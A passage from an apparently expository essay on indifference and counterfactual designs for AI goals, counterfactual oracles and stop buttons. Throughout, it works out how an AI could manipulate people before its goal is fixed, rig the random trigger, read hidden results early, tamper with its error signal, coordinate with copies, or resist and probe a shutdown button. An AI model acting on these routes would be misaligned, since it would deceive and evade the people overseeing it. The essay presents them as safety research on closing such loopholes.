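In the on-branch world the AI has persuaded nobody, yet its goal is B with 95% probability.

Designers could give every launch its own random draw, so that the restarted AI takes its goal from a world where the second launch also failed. The restarted AI would then gain nothing by persuading the people around it. But its work would still change them, and the original AI's goal would depend on those changes.

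### A filter with two stages

Armstrong's remedy sends the signal through two filters. The first blocks it with probability 1%, and the second blocks it with a tiny probability $\varepsilon$. People can see that the AI hasn't started, but they can't tell which filter blocked the signal. The AI takes its goal from the world where the second filter blocked the signal.

The signal stops at the first filter with probability 0.01. It gets past that filter and stops at the second with probability $0.99\varepsilon$. So if the AI doesn't start, people should believe that the first filter was responsible with probability

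$$\frac{0.01}{0.01 + 0.99\varepsilon} = \frac{1}{1+99\varepsilon} \approx 1 - 99\varepsilon.$$

If $\varepsilon$ is one in a million, that is about 99.99%. People in the world that sets the goal therefore behave as if an ordinary one-in-a-hundred failure had happened. The calculation works even if they know about both filters, so nobody has to lie to them about the design. But nobody can be allowed to inspect the equipment to find out which filter blocked the signal until the judgement is complete.

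The engineers who had a one-in-a-thousand doubt about their equipment now have much less reason to panic. The probability that they misunderstood it rises only to about 9%, because they now weigh 0.001 against 0.01 instead of against a millionth. Designers could reduce this still noticeable doubt by raising the 1% chance that the signal fails.

A 1% chance is also large enough for people to plan for. Armstrong suggests they might make commitments in advance, or take out some kind of insurance, so that they don't immediately try again. He adds that the method can't be used when the rare event is very dangerous, because people have to take seriously the more common event that looks like it.

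For setting a goal, the second filter seems unnecessary. People react in the same way to both failures, and the designers have already accepted a 1% chance that the AI won't start, so they could define the goal by the 1% failure alone. This would also make the AI's prediction easier. The AI knows about the difference between the filters, so with the second one in place it still has to reason about a one-in-a-million event. In his reply to Armstrong, Christiano also thought it natural to condition on reasonably likely events. Armstrong designed the filter for a wider family of proposals that rely on tiny probabilities.

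Another approach is to keep people from noticing that the launch failed. Armstrong and Levinstein suggest sealing the AI in a box with a substitute, such as a human, a chatbot or a random selection of internet messages, which produces the output if the AI is off. They intend this to make the two worlds easier to compare. If people in the world where the AI is off also had to choose a goal, they would neither panic nor restart the AI, but they would choose the goal after talking to the substitute and might repeat its output.

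### Preparing people for the failure

Commitments made before the draw are part of the history that both branches share. Somebody has to tell people that the launch may fail, how long they should leave the AI off, who will decide on its goal, and what question they will answer. In the branch where the AI turns on, almost none of this preparation gets used, but it still shapes the judgement the AI acts on.

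Even a dull administrative rule can matter. Suppose the plan says that if the group can't agree within a month, the goal will be B. Left to themselves, the members would fail to agree 40% of the time, and otherwise would choose A or B with equal probability. The chance of B is then $0.6 \times \tfrac12 + 0.4 = 0.7$, and the AI's expected score is

$$0.3 \times 10 + 0.7 \times 100 = 73,$$

compared with 55 if the two goals were equally likely. The rule adds 18 points without changing anyone's mind.

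If people write the plan before the AI has done anything, the AI has no part in their choices, though those choices may still be careless or self-serving. But if a company asks the AI during testing to draft the procedures for its own launch, and the AI's score includes what it achieves after the launch, the AI has a reason to propose that rule and to recommend particular members for the group. A human reviewer might find nothing wrong with either suggestion.

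The two-stage filter makes people calmer but requires longer preparation, and it matters who does the preparing. If people with opposing views wrote the plan without the AI's help, that would at least keep the AI's interests out of it.

### When the AI can influence the event

The on-signal leaves the AI no time to act before the draw. In *Utility indifference* (Armstrong, 2010), by contrast, the AI is already running while a person sits ready to blow it up. A quantum event, $X$, determines whether the explosives work, which they almost always do. The method groups worlds that have the same history up to $X$. Within each group, it adjusts the AI's score in worlds where the explosives work so that the average score there equals the average in worlds where the explosives fail. The AI then gains nothing by changing the probability of $X$, so it has no reason to disable the explosives.

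But the adjustment applies separately to each history. The AI can still choose a history in which both averages are higher, perhaps by making people more trusting before $X$ happens. Armstrong's theorem covers the AI's attitude to the probability of $X$ and does not rule out this choice.

A different problem arises if the AI can change what the event depends on. Armstrong illustrates this with a lottery. Suppose a button decides which of two goals an agent will have. To stop the agent from interfering, its designers make it assume that the probability of a press is 1/2, whatever it does. The agent can still work out how well things will go if someone presses the button and if nobody does.

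Let a lottery ticket cost 1 point and have a one-in-a-million chance of winning 1,000, with points counting equally under both goals. The ticket is a bad buy, since its true expected value is $0.001 - 1 = -0.999$. But the agent can build a device that ensures the button gets pressed only if the ticket wins. It then values the plan at

$$\tfrac12 \times 999 + \tfrac12 \times (-1) = 499.$$

The agent behaves as if it had an even chance of winning the lottery. In *All the indifference designs*, Armstrong calls this way of fixing an event's probability the "evidential counterfactual". He says its general fault is that the agent wants to make an outcome less likely if that makes the outcome better when it happens.

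An AI could use the same trick on the trigger that defines its goal. Suppose half of all possible publics lean towards A and half towards B, and the AI doesn't yet know which kind it is dealing with. It rewires the trigger to fire with probability $2\varepsilon$ if people lean towards B and never if they lean towards A. The overall probability is still $\varepsilon$, but

$$P(J=B \mid T_b) = \frac{\tfrac12 \times 2\varepsilon}{\tfrac12 \times 2\varepsilon + \tfrac12 \times 0} = 1.$$

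The AI has changed its goal without changing anyone's opinion. If it can do the rewiring only before it learns which way people lean, and can't undo it, the trigger still meets Armstrong and O'Rourke's requirement that no policy should change an event's expected probability. That requirement is too weak for a trigger that sets goals, which must be independent of people's opinions, and of everything else that bears on their judgement, whatever the AI does.

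### Letting a real decision control the agent

People often want an event that the agent can influence, such as a button press, to control what it does. Armstrong and O'Rourke's *causal counterfactual* is a way to allow this without giving the agent a reason to interfere. Let $X$ be the event. The agent should maximise reward $R_1$ if $X$ happens and $R_0$ if it doesn't. The designers add two auxiliary events, $Y_1$ and $Y_0$, and set the agent's reward to

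$$R = I_{Y_0}R_0 + I_{Y_1}R_1,$$

where each $I$ is 1 if its event happens and 0 if it doesn't. The auxiliary events must meet four conditions:

- The agent cannot rig either of them.
- After any history, $Y_1$ is no more likely than $X$ would be under the policy that makes $X$ least likely. $Y_0$ has the same relation to $X$ not happening.
- $Y_1$ is statistically independent of $R_1$, and $Y_0$ of $R_0$.
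- After any history, at least one of the two events is still possible.

By their theorem, the agent maximises $R_1$ if $X$ is certain whatever the agent does, and $R_0$ if $X$ is impossible whatever it does. If $X$ is certain, $Y_0$ has probability zero by the second condition, so only $I_{Y_1}R_1$ remains. Because $Y_1$ and $R_1$ are independent, the expected value of this product is the probability of $Y_1$ times the expected value of $R_1$. The agent can't change the probability of $Y_1$, so it does best by maximising $R_1$.

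In the wristband example, a human checks the ID of 1% of customers and corrects any mistakes. The two auxiliary events are that a human checked the customer and found valid ID, and that a human checked the customer and found none. The robot's reward for serving drinks now comes only from customers in that 1%, so it gains nothing at the bar by handing out extra wristbands at the door. When the robot later sees a wristband, it can rule out the second event, so it serves the drink. Its decision now depends on the actual wristband, which it did not when the designers used the imagined policy of always checking ID.

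The theorem covers only histories in which $X$ is already settled. Before that, the agent pursues a weighted mixture of the two rewards and may have reasons to influence people that are unrelated to the probability of $X$. Jessica Taylor gives an example in *Two problems with causal counterfactual utility indifference*. A hidden die determines what happens to a button. With probability $\varepsilon$ the button can't go down, with probability $\varepsilon$ it goes down by itself, and otherwise it works normally. Only the two rare cases count toward the AI's score. The AI has no reason to press the button or protect it, since pressing makes no difference in those cases.

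But in some of the worlds where the button can't go down, people try to press it and see that the AI keeps running. They may then try to destroy the AI by other means, such as bombs. The AI therefore has an incentive to manipulate people beforehand so that they won't resist. As before, making $\varepsilon$ smaller doesn't weaken this incentive.

Armstrong and O'Rourke's third condition excludes this example, because if people bomb the AI because the button failed, its reward is not independent of the failure. The theorem doesn't ensure that people won't react this way, so the designers would have to. Taylor considers telling people in advance not to use bombs, but thinks this is brittle and unrealistic. The two-stage filter also relies on advance instructions, but leaving a machine off for a month is much easier than standing by while a machine ignores its stop button.

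Taylor also points out that an AI that cares only about the rare cases will accept terrible bets. It would agree to give up everything it owned if the die came out the usual way, in return for a modest payment if it didn't. An AI that takes its goal from the failed launch but earns its score on-branch doesn't have this problem, because it bets on the world it is in.

### Correcting for influence afterwards

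Some indifference methods let the agent influence people and then cancel the benefit. The version Armstrong prefers in *All the indifference designs* measures how far each action is expected to shift the probability of each goal, then shifts the probabilities back. If the AI's essay raises the chance of B from 1/2 to 1, the correction returns it to 1/2, so the AI gains nothing by sending the essay. The correction also removes the benefit of the lottery trick. But if the AI sends the essay for some other reason, it ends up with an even mixture of A and B as its goal while everyone around it wants B.

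Armstrong and O'Rourke's corrective rewards deal more directly with what an agent does before its goal changes. Suppose the AI works on some initial task, with reward $R$, until the branch point, and then switches to a new reward $R'$ that people's judgement determines. At the switch, it receives a one-off payment of

$$C = V^*(R) - V(R'),$$

where $V^*(R)$ is the most it could have expected to earn by continuing with $R$, and $V(R')$ is what it expects to earn from the new goal. The payment cancels the value of the new goal, so until the switch the AI plans as if it would keep working on $R$ for ever. It no longer gains 45 points by sending the essay early.

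The AI may still send the essay if persuading people helps with the initial task, so designers would need to choose that task with care. The arrangement is also unstable, because the AI would neither gain nor lose by deleting the correction. Armstrong and O'Rourke suggest making it more stable by cancelling slightly less than the full value of the new goal. If the AI keeps 1% of that value, the early essay is worth 0.45 points to it, and an AI with no better option would send the essay even for that small gain.

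### When to make the draw

The best time for the draw depends on when it first affects people, as well as on when it happens.

| The draw | The AI's actions that off-branch people share | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Settled at launch, by blocking the on-signal | None | People may panic or restart the AI |
| Settled before launch, but sealed until later | Everything until someone opens the result | The AI may learn the result early |
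| Still to come when the AI starts acting | Everything until the draw | The AI may tamper with the draw or with what it controls |

Blocking the on-signal gives the AI the least opportunity to shape its own goal. But once the AI is running, it knows that the signal got through, so it has to reason about a world it knows isn't real. *Which counterfactuals should an AI follow* gives an example of how this can go wrong. A journalist blurts out that the accused took part in a brawl, and the judge tells the jury to assume he didn't. If the jurors accept the assumption and also try to explain why the journalist and judge spoke as they did, they may infer a conspiracy to frame him, and so find him innocent.

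An AI could make the same mistake with a message thanking it for its first month of work. If it assumes that it never started, it may explain the message as part of an elaborate fraud, and people caught up in such a fraud might want different things from an AI. It has to set aside observations that depend on its having run, while keeping those that tell it what people are like. The essay suggests imagining the closest world in which the assumption would be unremarkable, but this requires a measure of how close two worlds are.

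Armstrong also allows a sealed result, which doesn't offer the same protection as a blocked on-signal. The AI can't alter a draw that has already happened, but if the result stays in an envelope for a month, the AI can talk to people throughout that month. They live through the same month whichever result is inside, so for the purpose of influence the branch point is the opening of the envelope.

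An AI that could read the envelope early could also plan to send its essay only if the result showed that it was about to be switched off. The essay would then reach the people whose judgement sets its goal, and nobody would see it on-branch, where the designers almost certainly are. The plan works only if the AI would carry it out even after learning that it was about to be switched off and would earn nothing. In *Utility indifference*, Armstrong recommends a quantum measurement partly because the AI can't work out the result beforehand. If it could, his correction might require dividing zero by zero.

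A quantum draw made after the AI has started solves the problem of early knowledge, but everything the AI did before the draw is the same whichever way it turns out. The AI might also interfere with the wire that carries the result instead of the measurement itself. Designers still sometimes have to use a late draw. If they want to hide an AI's answer from the people who will judge it, the AI has to produce the answer first.

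## Hiding an oracle's answers at random

A counterfactual oracle is a question-answering AI whose answers may be hidden. After it answers, a random draw decides whether anyone will read the answer. The oracle predicts some fact, such as a company's profit, rather than learning what people want. But people's actions affect such facts, so an oracle that influences people can make its own predictions come true.

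### Predictions that change what they predict

*Predicting perverse donors* describes a donor who has written a charity a cheque for £1,000,000 and asks the charity to predict the gift before handing it over. The donor then replaces the cheque with one for £1 less than the charity predicted, so the only accurate prediction is zero. If the donor instead gives £1 more than predicted, up to a limit of £2,000,000, the only accurate prediction is £2,000,000. In both cases, the accurate prediction does not depend on the amount of the original cheque.

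In a more realistic case, a business owner's company earns a hundred thousand dollars a year, and an AI predicts that next year's profit will be zero. The owner assumes the AI has foreseen a disaster and closes the company, so the profit is zero.

An oracle rewarded for being right has a reason to look for predictions like this. *Unbiased Canonical Set-Valued Oracles Via Lattice Theory* (2026) points out that there may be several. The oracle could then choose whichever suits it.

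### Reward only when nobody reads the answer

Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017), in *Safe Uses of AI Oracles*, remove this reason by separating the answers that people read from the answers that earn a reward. The oracle gives an answer $o$ about some quantity $F$. With a small probability, an *erasure event* $E$ then hides the answer from everyone. An automatic system waits until the true value of $F$ is known, compares it with $o$ and rewards the oracle. If there is no erasure, the oracle gets zero and shuts down, and only then do people read the answer. Its reward is therefore

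$$R' = I_E\, R,$$

where $I_E$ is 1 if the erasure happens and 0 otherwise, and $R$ measures accuracy. If $R$ is minus the squared error, the expected reward is

$$-P(E)\left[\operatorname{Var}(F \mid E) + \big(\mathbb{E}(F \mid E) - o\big)^2\right].$$

Nobody reads the answer when $E$ happens, so the oracle's answer can't change $\operatorname{Var}(F \mid E)$ or $\mathbb{E}(F \mid E)$. Its best answer is $o = \mathbb{E}(F \mid E)$, the value it would expect if its answer stayed hidden. The probability of erasure multiplies the whole expression, so it doesn't affect which answer is best.

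The erasure is the trigger, and the branch point is the moment when people would otherwise read the answer. Unlike the AI in the earlier A/B example, which took its goal from the off-branch world but earned its score on-branch, the oracle earns its reward off-branch, where nobody reads its answer. Armstrong and O'Rourke make the pessimistic assumption that at least one possible answer would persuade people to release the oracle, and that release would bring it the highest possible reward. Even then, the oracle gains nothing by giving that answer, because people read it only after the oracle has shut down with a reward of zero. *Understanding Agent Incentives using Causal Influence Diagrams. Part I* (2019) describes this as alternating between a mode in which people read the answers and a mode in which the oracle earns rewards, so the oracle can't influence the world when it has an incentive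 to.

Armstrong and O'Rourke tried the design on a small neural network that predicts the profits of 26 fictional companies. If nobody reads the prediction, the companies earn 25, 24, and so on down to 0. If people do read it, the company earns 70% of what it would have earned anyway plus 60% of the predicted figure. Take the company that would earn 6. The counterfactual oracle learns to predict 6, and when people read this the profit becomes

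$$0.7 \times 6 + 0.6 \times 6 = 7.8.$$

An oracle rewarded for correctly predicting what actually happens would need a prediction $p$ that satisfies $p = 4.2 + 0.6p$. It would therefore predict 10.5, and the company would earn exactly that.

The network learned only from cases where its answer was erased, and its error in those cases fell to zero. Its error did not fall to zero when people read its answer, because it was predicting the profit each company would have made if nobody had read it. Under the experiment's rules, a fully trained network's prediction is off by 30% of that profit whenever people read it.

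This makes the design awkward for someone who wants to know next year's profit, but it suits warnings. *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (2021) notes that people who ask about future risks want predictions they can then prevent from coming true. The paper also describes a variant in which answers are erased only in the oracle's planning model. People then never lose a real answer, but the oracle has to work out from its model what would have happened after an erasure.

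With real erasures, people must do whatever the question assumes even when they get no answer. If they ask whether a medical treatment will work, for example, they must still test it when the answer is erased. Armstrong and O'Rourke also warn against putting an erased question to a second oracle. Suppose people do this with the company that would earn 6. The second oracle predicts 6, people read that, and the company earns 7.8. The first oracle can foresee this, so it predicts about 7.8, and when people read that prediction, as they usually do, the company earns 8.88. If people keep asking until they get an answer, erasures only delay it, and the oracles end up predicting 10.5, as they would without erasures.

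One reader suggested that each oracle should assume people will ignore all its future answers too. Armstrong replied that this makes every answer depend on a long run of erasures, which is extremely unlikely and would leave the people living through it very frustrated. He preferred to discourage people from asking again.

### A fresh draw every round

So far the oracle has answered a single question. Someone who uses it every week makes a new draw each time, and each draw is a branch point. By the tenth week, people have probably read nine answers.

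Armstrong set this out in a version of the oracle that predicts a sequence of observations and needs no reward function. Before round $n$, the history is

$$h_{n-1} = o_0\, p_1\, o_1 \dots p_{n-1}\, o_{n-1},$$

where each $p$ is a prediction and each $o$ is now the observation that follows it. In rounds with an erasure, the oracle also receives a signal $e$. It chooses $p_n$ as the best prediction of $o_n$ given $h_{n-1}$ and $e$, that is, on the assumption that nobody will read $p_n$. If no information leaks out, then for any two predictions $p_n$ and $p'_n$,

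$$P(o_n \mid h_{n-1}\, e\, p_n) = P(o_n \mid h_{n-1}\, e\, p'_n).$$

The oracle's current prediction therefore can't affect the observation used to judge the oracle. But $h_{n-1}$ contains the earlier predictions, most of which people read. The people who produce $o_n$ have lived through that history, whether or not the answer in round $n$ stays hidden.

Armstrong pointed out that users can use the same oracle to test for manipulation, by comparing its prediction given $h_{n-1}$ alone with its prediction given $h_{n-1}$ and an erasure. A large difference means that reading the answer could change the outcome a lot.

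Suppose a town is going to vote on a new bridge, and an oracle predicts the result of a weekly opinion poll. Without any predictions, support would stay at 50%. Each published prediction, whatever the figure, gets people talking about the bridge and closes half the gap between current support and 90%. If people have read all the earlier predictions, the test gives these results:

| Week | Support if this week's prediction is hidden | Support if people read it | Difference found by the test | Effect of earlier predictions |
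|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 70% | 20 points | 0 points |
| 2 | 70% | 80% | 10 points | 20 points |
| 3 | 80% | 85% | 5 points | 30 points |
| 6 | 88.75% | 89.4% | 0.6 points | 38.75 points |

By week 6 the test detects almost no influence, although the oracle's predictions have already raised support by nearly 39 points, because both of the figures being compared include that rise. The oracle appears to have had less influence as its room for further influence shrinks.

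Users could add up the differences from earlier weeks. Here that gives the right total, because each prediction has its full effect in the week people read it and the effect lasts. But suppose one week's prediction makes people trust the oracle more without changing that week's poll. The test shows no difference that week, and when the extra trust later affects support, it affects both of the figures being compared, so the total leaves it out.

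Another approach is to withhold the predictions from the same people every week. In medicine, doctors use a model's predictions to decide whom to treat, and successful treatment makes those patients look less at risk in the data used to update the model. *Ethical considerations of use of hold-out sets in clinical prediction model management* (Chislett, Aslett and colleagues, 2024) discusses keeping a group of patients whose care the model does not guide. A group that kept the same members would show what happens without any of the earlier predictions, as long as their doctors didn't pick up habits from using the model on others. But its members would also go without whatever help the predictions provide, which raises ethical questions.

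### Caring about one answer or many

Whether the oracle would try to exploit this shared history depends on how far ahead it cares about reward. Armstrong and O'Rourke assume that its tasks are *episodic*, meaning that each question and answer forms a self-contained episode and the oracle wants only the reward for the current one. When it answers in week 1, it therefore gains nothing from making the townspeople easier to predict in week 2. Its answers may still shift support for the bridge over time, but only as a side effect.

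*Predicting perverse donors* describes the risk that an AI could gradually learn to manipulate people by noticing which of its ordinary predictions tend to come true once people hear them. A counterfactual oracle with this limited concern doesn't get that training, because it never earns a reward for a prediction that people have read.

The incentive returns if the oracle cares about its total reward over many episodes:

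$$\sum_n I_{E_n} R_n.$$

Suppose it expects a company to earn 6 this year, and each year's answer has a 1% chance of erasure. If it answers 3 instead, it adds $3^2 = 9$ to its expected squared error, but this costs it something only if an erasure happens. If people read the gloomy answer, the managers take fewer risks, which lowers the variance of profits by 1 in each of the next ten years. The change in its expected total reward is

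$$-0.01 \times 9 \;+\; 0.99 \times 10 \times 0.01 \times 1 = 0.009.$$

The false answer pays, and as with the early persuasive essay, a rarer trigger makes it slightly more attractive.

If only nine more years remained, the false answer would not be worthwhile. *Individual Disempowerment through an Advice Channel* (2026) proves a similar result for an oracle that advises someone over many rounds. If its influence starts from zero in each episode and doesn't fade within it, building up influence pays only when the episode lasts longer than

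$$\tau^* = 1 + \frac{\ln k}{\ln \gamma}$$

rounds. Here $\gamma$ is the weight the oracle gives to each round relative to the one before, and $k$ is a number between 0 and 1 that depends on $\gamma$ and the details of the model. The result applies when $\gamma$ is high enough for influence ever to be worth building. With $\gamma = 0.9$ and $k = 0.5$, for instance, the threshold is about 7.6 rounds.

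In that model, starting a new episode also erases the influence of the last one. But when a counterfactual oracle's episode ends, the townspeople still remember what it told them, even though its goal no longer covers what happens next.

An oracle that cares about later episodes may also want to change which questions people ask. Rubi and Johannes note in *Underspecification of Oracle AI* that such an oracle could raise its total accuracy by attracting a rapid stream of easy questions, or reduce its total error by discouraging people from asking at all. They add that the most predictable worlds may be those where all humans are dead or under an AI's control.

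### Training an oracle to care about one answer

A reward for a single episode is easy to write down, but it is harder to be sure that training will produce an oracle that optimizes only that reward. Wei Dai (2019), in *Counterfactual Oracles = online supervised learning with random selection of training episodes*, translates the design into ordinary machine learning. Supervised learning adjusts a model according to how far its predictions are from the correct answers, called labels. On this reading, an erasure means that the current episode has become a training example. The label must come from a process that the model's answer can't affect, so the answer stays hidden until the label is ready.

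Wei Dai takes the argument for random selection from Christiano's *Counterfactual oversight vs. training data*. A system trained once on old data may do badly when the world changes. If developers instead keep training it on new cases, chosen at random after it has answered them, it can't tell as it answers which cases will be used for training. Its good behaviour on the training cases should then carry over to the rest.

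But this continued training also gives the model a shared history with the people who provide its labels. By week 500, they have read most of the previous 499 answers. Even if the model predicts them very accurately, it may be predicting people its answers have changed. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (2026) proposes training a predictor on a fixed dataset, so that nothing it tells users affects its training. But such a predictor also misses the regular corrections that Wei Dai's version gets from new cases.

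In the discussion under Wei Dai's post, Alex Turner, an alignment researcher, objected that a capable oracle might tamper with the physical system that computes its error. Christiano replied that gradient descent, the usual training method, would not optimise for such tampering. A model might still turn out that way, but he regarded that as a problem of *inner alignment*, or whether a trained model pursues the objective it was trained on. Wei Dai then pointed out that even a model whose goal really is to match its answer to the label could try to change the label. Developers would need a model that ignores any influence it has over the label, which Wei Dai called "a rather unnatural kind of agent".

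Another participant, Ofer, described a training method that would favour long-term influence. After each episode, the method leaves the model unchanged if it succeeded and scrambles it completely if it failed. A model that survives for a long time probably behaves in ways that help it succeed in later episodes, even though the method uses only the current episode's result.

Wei Dai replied that gradient descent works differently because it adjusts the model to reduce the error in a single episode, so it should push the model away from accepting a larger error now in return for smaller errors later. Ofer agreed, though he thought his argument might still apply to evolutionary methods. Christiano added that most training methods in use are known to optimise, at least roughly, for reward within each episode. *MONA* (2025) applies a similar restriction within a task by training an agent only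 on the reward for its next action.

Evan Hubinger, another alignment researcher, was less reassured. He thought that models that care about the future might be simpler or easier to find in training, and that a model that learns to plan ahead within an episode might keep planning past the episode's end.

Wei Dai's argument is strongest when influence lowers the oracle's score. Gradient descent would discourage the oracle from predicting 3 instead of 6, because that answer does badly whenever an erasure happens. The argument is much weaker when influence doesn't affect the score, as when the oracle chooses between two equally accurate answers and one would make readers more trusting. Rubi and Johannes consider an oracle that uses later episodes only to break such ties, but they think training is unlikely to produce one.

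Michaël Trazzi raised related objections in a discussion of Armstrong and O'Rourke's paper. An intelligent oracle would realise that nearly identical oracles will face similar questions after it shuts down. If it wants them to succeed too, it still has a reason to escape. One reply was that this depends on the oracle's decision theory. An oracle that considers only what its own answer causes, and wants only its own reward, has no reason to help its successors. Trazzi accepted this but doubted that shutting the oracle down after each answer would by itself make it care only about that answer. Rubi and Johannes add that an oracle might treat its choice as evidence of what similar oracles choose. It could then give a manipulative answer, expecting the others to do the same and make its own question easier.

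Trazzi also worried about the period before the oracle becomes accurate. It learns only from erasures, so people read nearly all of its early answers, and one might happen to persuade them to release it. If it needs 10,000 graded answers and one answer in a thousand is erased, it will give about ten million answers during training. Others replied that it would be extraordinarily unlikely to produce such a persuasive answer by chance. That seems right, but ten million mediocre predictions could easily have ordinary effects on their readers, who help produce the later labels. Another participant suggested training the oracle before deployment and using erasures only to keep it up to date, and Trazzi agreed that this should work.

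### Several AIs with separate draws

With a single oracle, only its past answers affect the people in the off-branch world. When several AIs each have their own random draw, current answers also reach those people, because erasing one AI's answer doesn't erase the others.

Rubi and Johannes imagine that OpenAI and DeepMind each ask their own counterfactual oracle about semiconductor prices. Each oracle predicts what will happen if nobody sees its answer, but expects people to see the other's. Each oracle therefore has to predict the effects of the other's prediction, and the two can end up with a self-fulfilling prediction.

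The company that would earn 6 shows how far this can go. Suppose there are two oracles, each with a separate 1% chance of erasure, and people respond to the average of the predictions they read. When one oracle's answer disappears, people respond to the other's. If both predict $p$, then

$$p = 0.99\,(4.2 + 0.6p) + 0.01 \times 6,$$

so $p$ is about 10.4. A single draw that hides both answers brings the prediction back to 6.

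| Arrangement | Prediction | Profit when people read it |
|---|---|---|
| Oracle rewarded for what actually happens | 10.5 | 10.5 |
| One counterfactual oracle | 6 | 7.8 |
| The same, but people put an erased question to one more oracle | about 7.8 | about 8.9 |
| Two counterfactual oracles with separate draws | about 10.4 | about 10.4 |
| Two counterfactual oracles with a shared draw | 6 | 7.8 |

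With separate draws, the two oracles almost entirely undo the effect of the erasures without trying to manipulate anyone, because each honestly predicts a world that contains the other.

AIs that do want to manipulate people create a similar problem. In *Eliciting latent knowledge*, Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021) consider a person whose values change after seeing a carefully chosen advertisement. To detect this, they imagine consulting the many possible versions of that person who saw other advertisements. If only the version who saw the actual advertisement wants a world full of paperclips, the others can reject the idea.

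Wei Dai asked what would happen if most of the possible advertisements pushed people towards the same goal. Christiano replied that two AIs are enough to cause trouble if the comparison varies only one AI's decision. Both try to manipulate him, and if one fails the other succeeds, so he sees "no variation in my preferences".

In the earlier A/B example, suppose two AIs each send people the essay that makes them choose goal B. If only one AI is silenced, people still choose B because they read the other's essay. The chance of B returns to 1/2 only when both are silent. A test that silences one AI at a time would therefore not detect either one's influence.

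If each AI takes its goal from the world where it alone is silent, an essay it sends after its branch point still reaches the people who set the other AI's goal. An AI that doesn't care about the other's goal gains nothing from this. But two copies of the same system might each want both to pursue B, and each could then persuade the people who set the other's goal to choose B.

Christiano's proposed remedy is to take the counterfactual over all the AIs' decisions together. He wasn't sure this was realistic, but thought that if it worked in ordinary cases, it would probably work in this slightly exotic one too. He also thought it quite plausible that many manipulators would want to push him in the same direction.

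With a random trigger, the remedy is a single draw that silences every AI at once. Separate draws would coincide far too rarely for training. Two AIs with separate 1% draws are both silent one time in 10,000, and ten of them are all silent one time in $10^{20}$. One commenter on counterfactual oracles observed that groups that build their own would have to agree to use the same random number generator in the same way. Competing companies may not want to lose all their answers at the same moment, and any company that stays out of the agreement keeps influencing people while the others are silent.

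Deciding which systems the draw should cover is also hard. Trading programs make predictions that move markets, and people can create an asset bubble without any machine. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023) recommends a counterfactual world with no other predictive AIs, or one where people ignore them all. Rubi and Johannes point out that a world where nobody can build an oracle would be very different from ours, and that no random draw can produce real examples of it for training. One of their readers suggested a smaller change, in which oracles exist but nobody can ever read their answers.

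Silencing everything also removes good advice. Wei Dai asked Christiano why his method wouldn't filter out a friend's sound arguments along with the manipulative ones. Christiano agreed that it would, unless the person specifically wanted to hear such arguments. People who can't tell whether a friend is helping or manipulating them would need another way to find out.

Even a shared draw hides the oracles' answers only in the round in which it happens. If the town consulted several oracles about its bridge, and one draw hid all their answers in week 6, the residents would still have read every oracle's predictions from the first five weeks.

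## A stop-button design with coins tossed at unknown times

In the designs so far, a chance event determines whether the AI runs or whether anyone reads its answer. *Stop button* (tailcalled, 2021) proposes a design in which chance determines whether people want to stop the AI. It is meant to solve the *shutdown problem*, which is how to build an AI that lets people switch it off, does not try to influence whether they do, and otherwise does its job well.

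### A score with two cases

Let $V$ be the AI's score on whatever goal it would otherwise have had, such as making paperclips. Let $B$ be 1 if someone presses the stop button and the AI then shuts down, say within a minute, and 0 otherwise. The AI judges every plan in two imagined cases. In case $s$, someone tries to press the button whatever the AI does. In case $f$, nobody tries, again whatever the AI does. Its total score is

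$$U = B_s + V_f,$$

where $B_s$ is the value of $B$ in the first case and $V_f$ is the value of $V$ in the second.

A simpler rule would score the AI by $B$ if people actually try to stop it and by $V$ if they don't. Under that rule, an AI that expects to score only 0.4 from $V$ gains 0.6 by frightening people into pressing the button, and one that expects to score 5 gains by reassuring or deceiving people who would otherwise have stopped it. Neither tactic helps under tailcalled's rule, because each case fixes in advance what people want. With a working button and 0.4 expected from $V$, the AI scores 1.4 whether or not it frightens people.

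The AI also has reason to leave the button alone. If it disabled the button, it would lose a point in case $s$ and gain almost nothing in case $f$, where people would press the button only by accident. If the AI pressed the button itself, it would lose $V_f$ and gain very little, since people will press it in case $s$ anyway.

The AI acts as though a fair coin has decided whether it should stop, and as though people's wishes reveal the result. The coin is the trigger, but it exists only in the AI's model of the world. To produce an AI that plans this way, tailcalled suggests training it in simulations that keep physics separate from people's wishes. The designers can then swap in people who want to press the button, or people who don't, and reward the AI for $B$ or $V$ accordingly.

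The A/B designs were vulnerable because the AI could send its persuasive essay before the branch point. In this design, the AI assumes that no essay can change what people want, so it has no reason to persuade anyone, even before the branch point.

tailcalled admits several flaws. The AI might build an elaborate system for monitoring people, so that it could press the button more reliably than they can. It would have no reason to make the machines it had built stop when it did. The prospect of a shutdown would not make it behave better either, since it assumes that nothing it does can make people want to stop it. Designers would also have to decide whose wishes count, because a strict reading of "no human tries" requires all of humanity to agree that the AI should keep running.

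### One coin at the start

Nate Soares, who had earlier objected to Armstrong's counterfactuals, asked what would happen if the AI did something alarming and gave people an obvious reason to stop it. The AI might conclude that its own behaviour, not the coin, had caused their alarm, and could then ignore them. tailcalled replied that the training would cover this. The designers would let the AI act, possibly giving people good reasons to object, and then switch to people who wanted to press the button. An AI that had blocked the button would lose its point.

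Soares preferred to set the training aside and ask what the finished AI would believe and want. In the first version they discussed, someone tosses a coin before the AI starts. Heads means people will eventually try to stop the AI, and tails means they never will. The AI can't see the result but would benefit from knowing it. If it knew the coin had landed tails, for example, it could stop spending effort on keeping the button usable.

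Soares suggested that the AI could find out how the coin had landed by frightening people. If they went for the button, the coin had landed heads; otherwise, it had landed tails. An AI that did this early would outperform one that kept preparing for both possibilities.

tailcalled agreed that the AI had a strong incentive to find out which case it was in, but denied that frightening people would help. The simulated people would never react to the AI, so it could learn just as much by watching them. Soares's test works only if people react normally except when the coin prevents it. In that case, a frightened person who stays away from the button reveals that the coin is tails.

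They also disagreed about whether training could prevent such behaviour by never rewarding it. tailcalled argued that an AI would not learn to frighten people if doing so never improved its score. Soares answered that evolution never selected people for inventing condoms, but people invented them using general abilities that had evolved for other reasons.

### A second coin that may still lie ahead

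During this exchange, tailcalled corrected their description of the training. Some simulations would start with people who didn't want to stop the AI and switch partway through to people who did, so the AI couldn't tell at the start which case it was in.

Soares took this to mean that there were two coins. The first determined what people wanted at the start. The second landed at some unknown later time and determined what they wanted from then on and whether the AI should earn its score from $B$ or $V$. He supposed the wait for the second coin had a half-life of one year.

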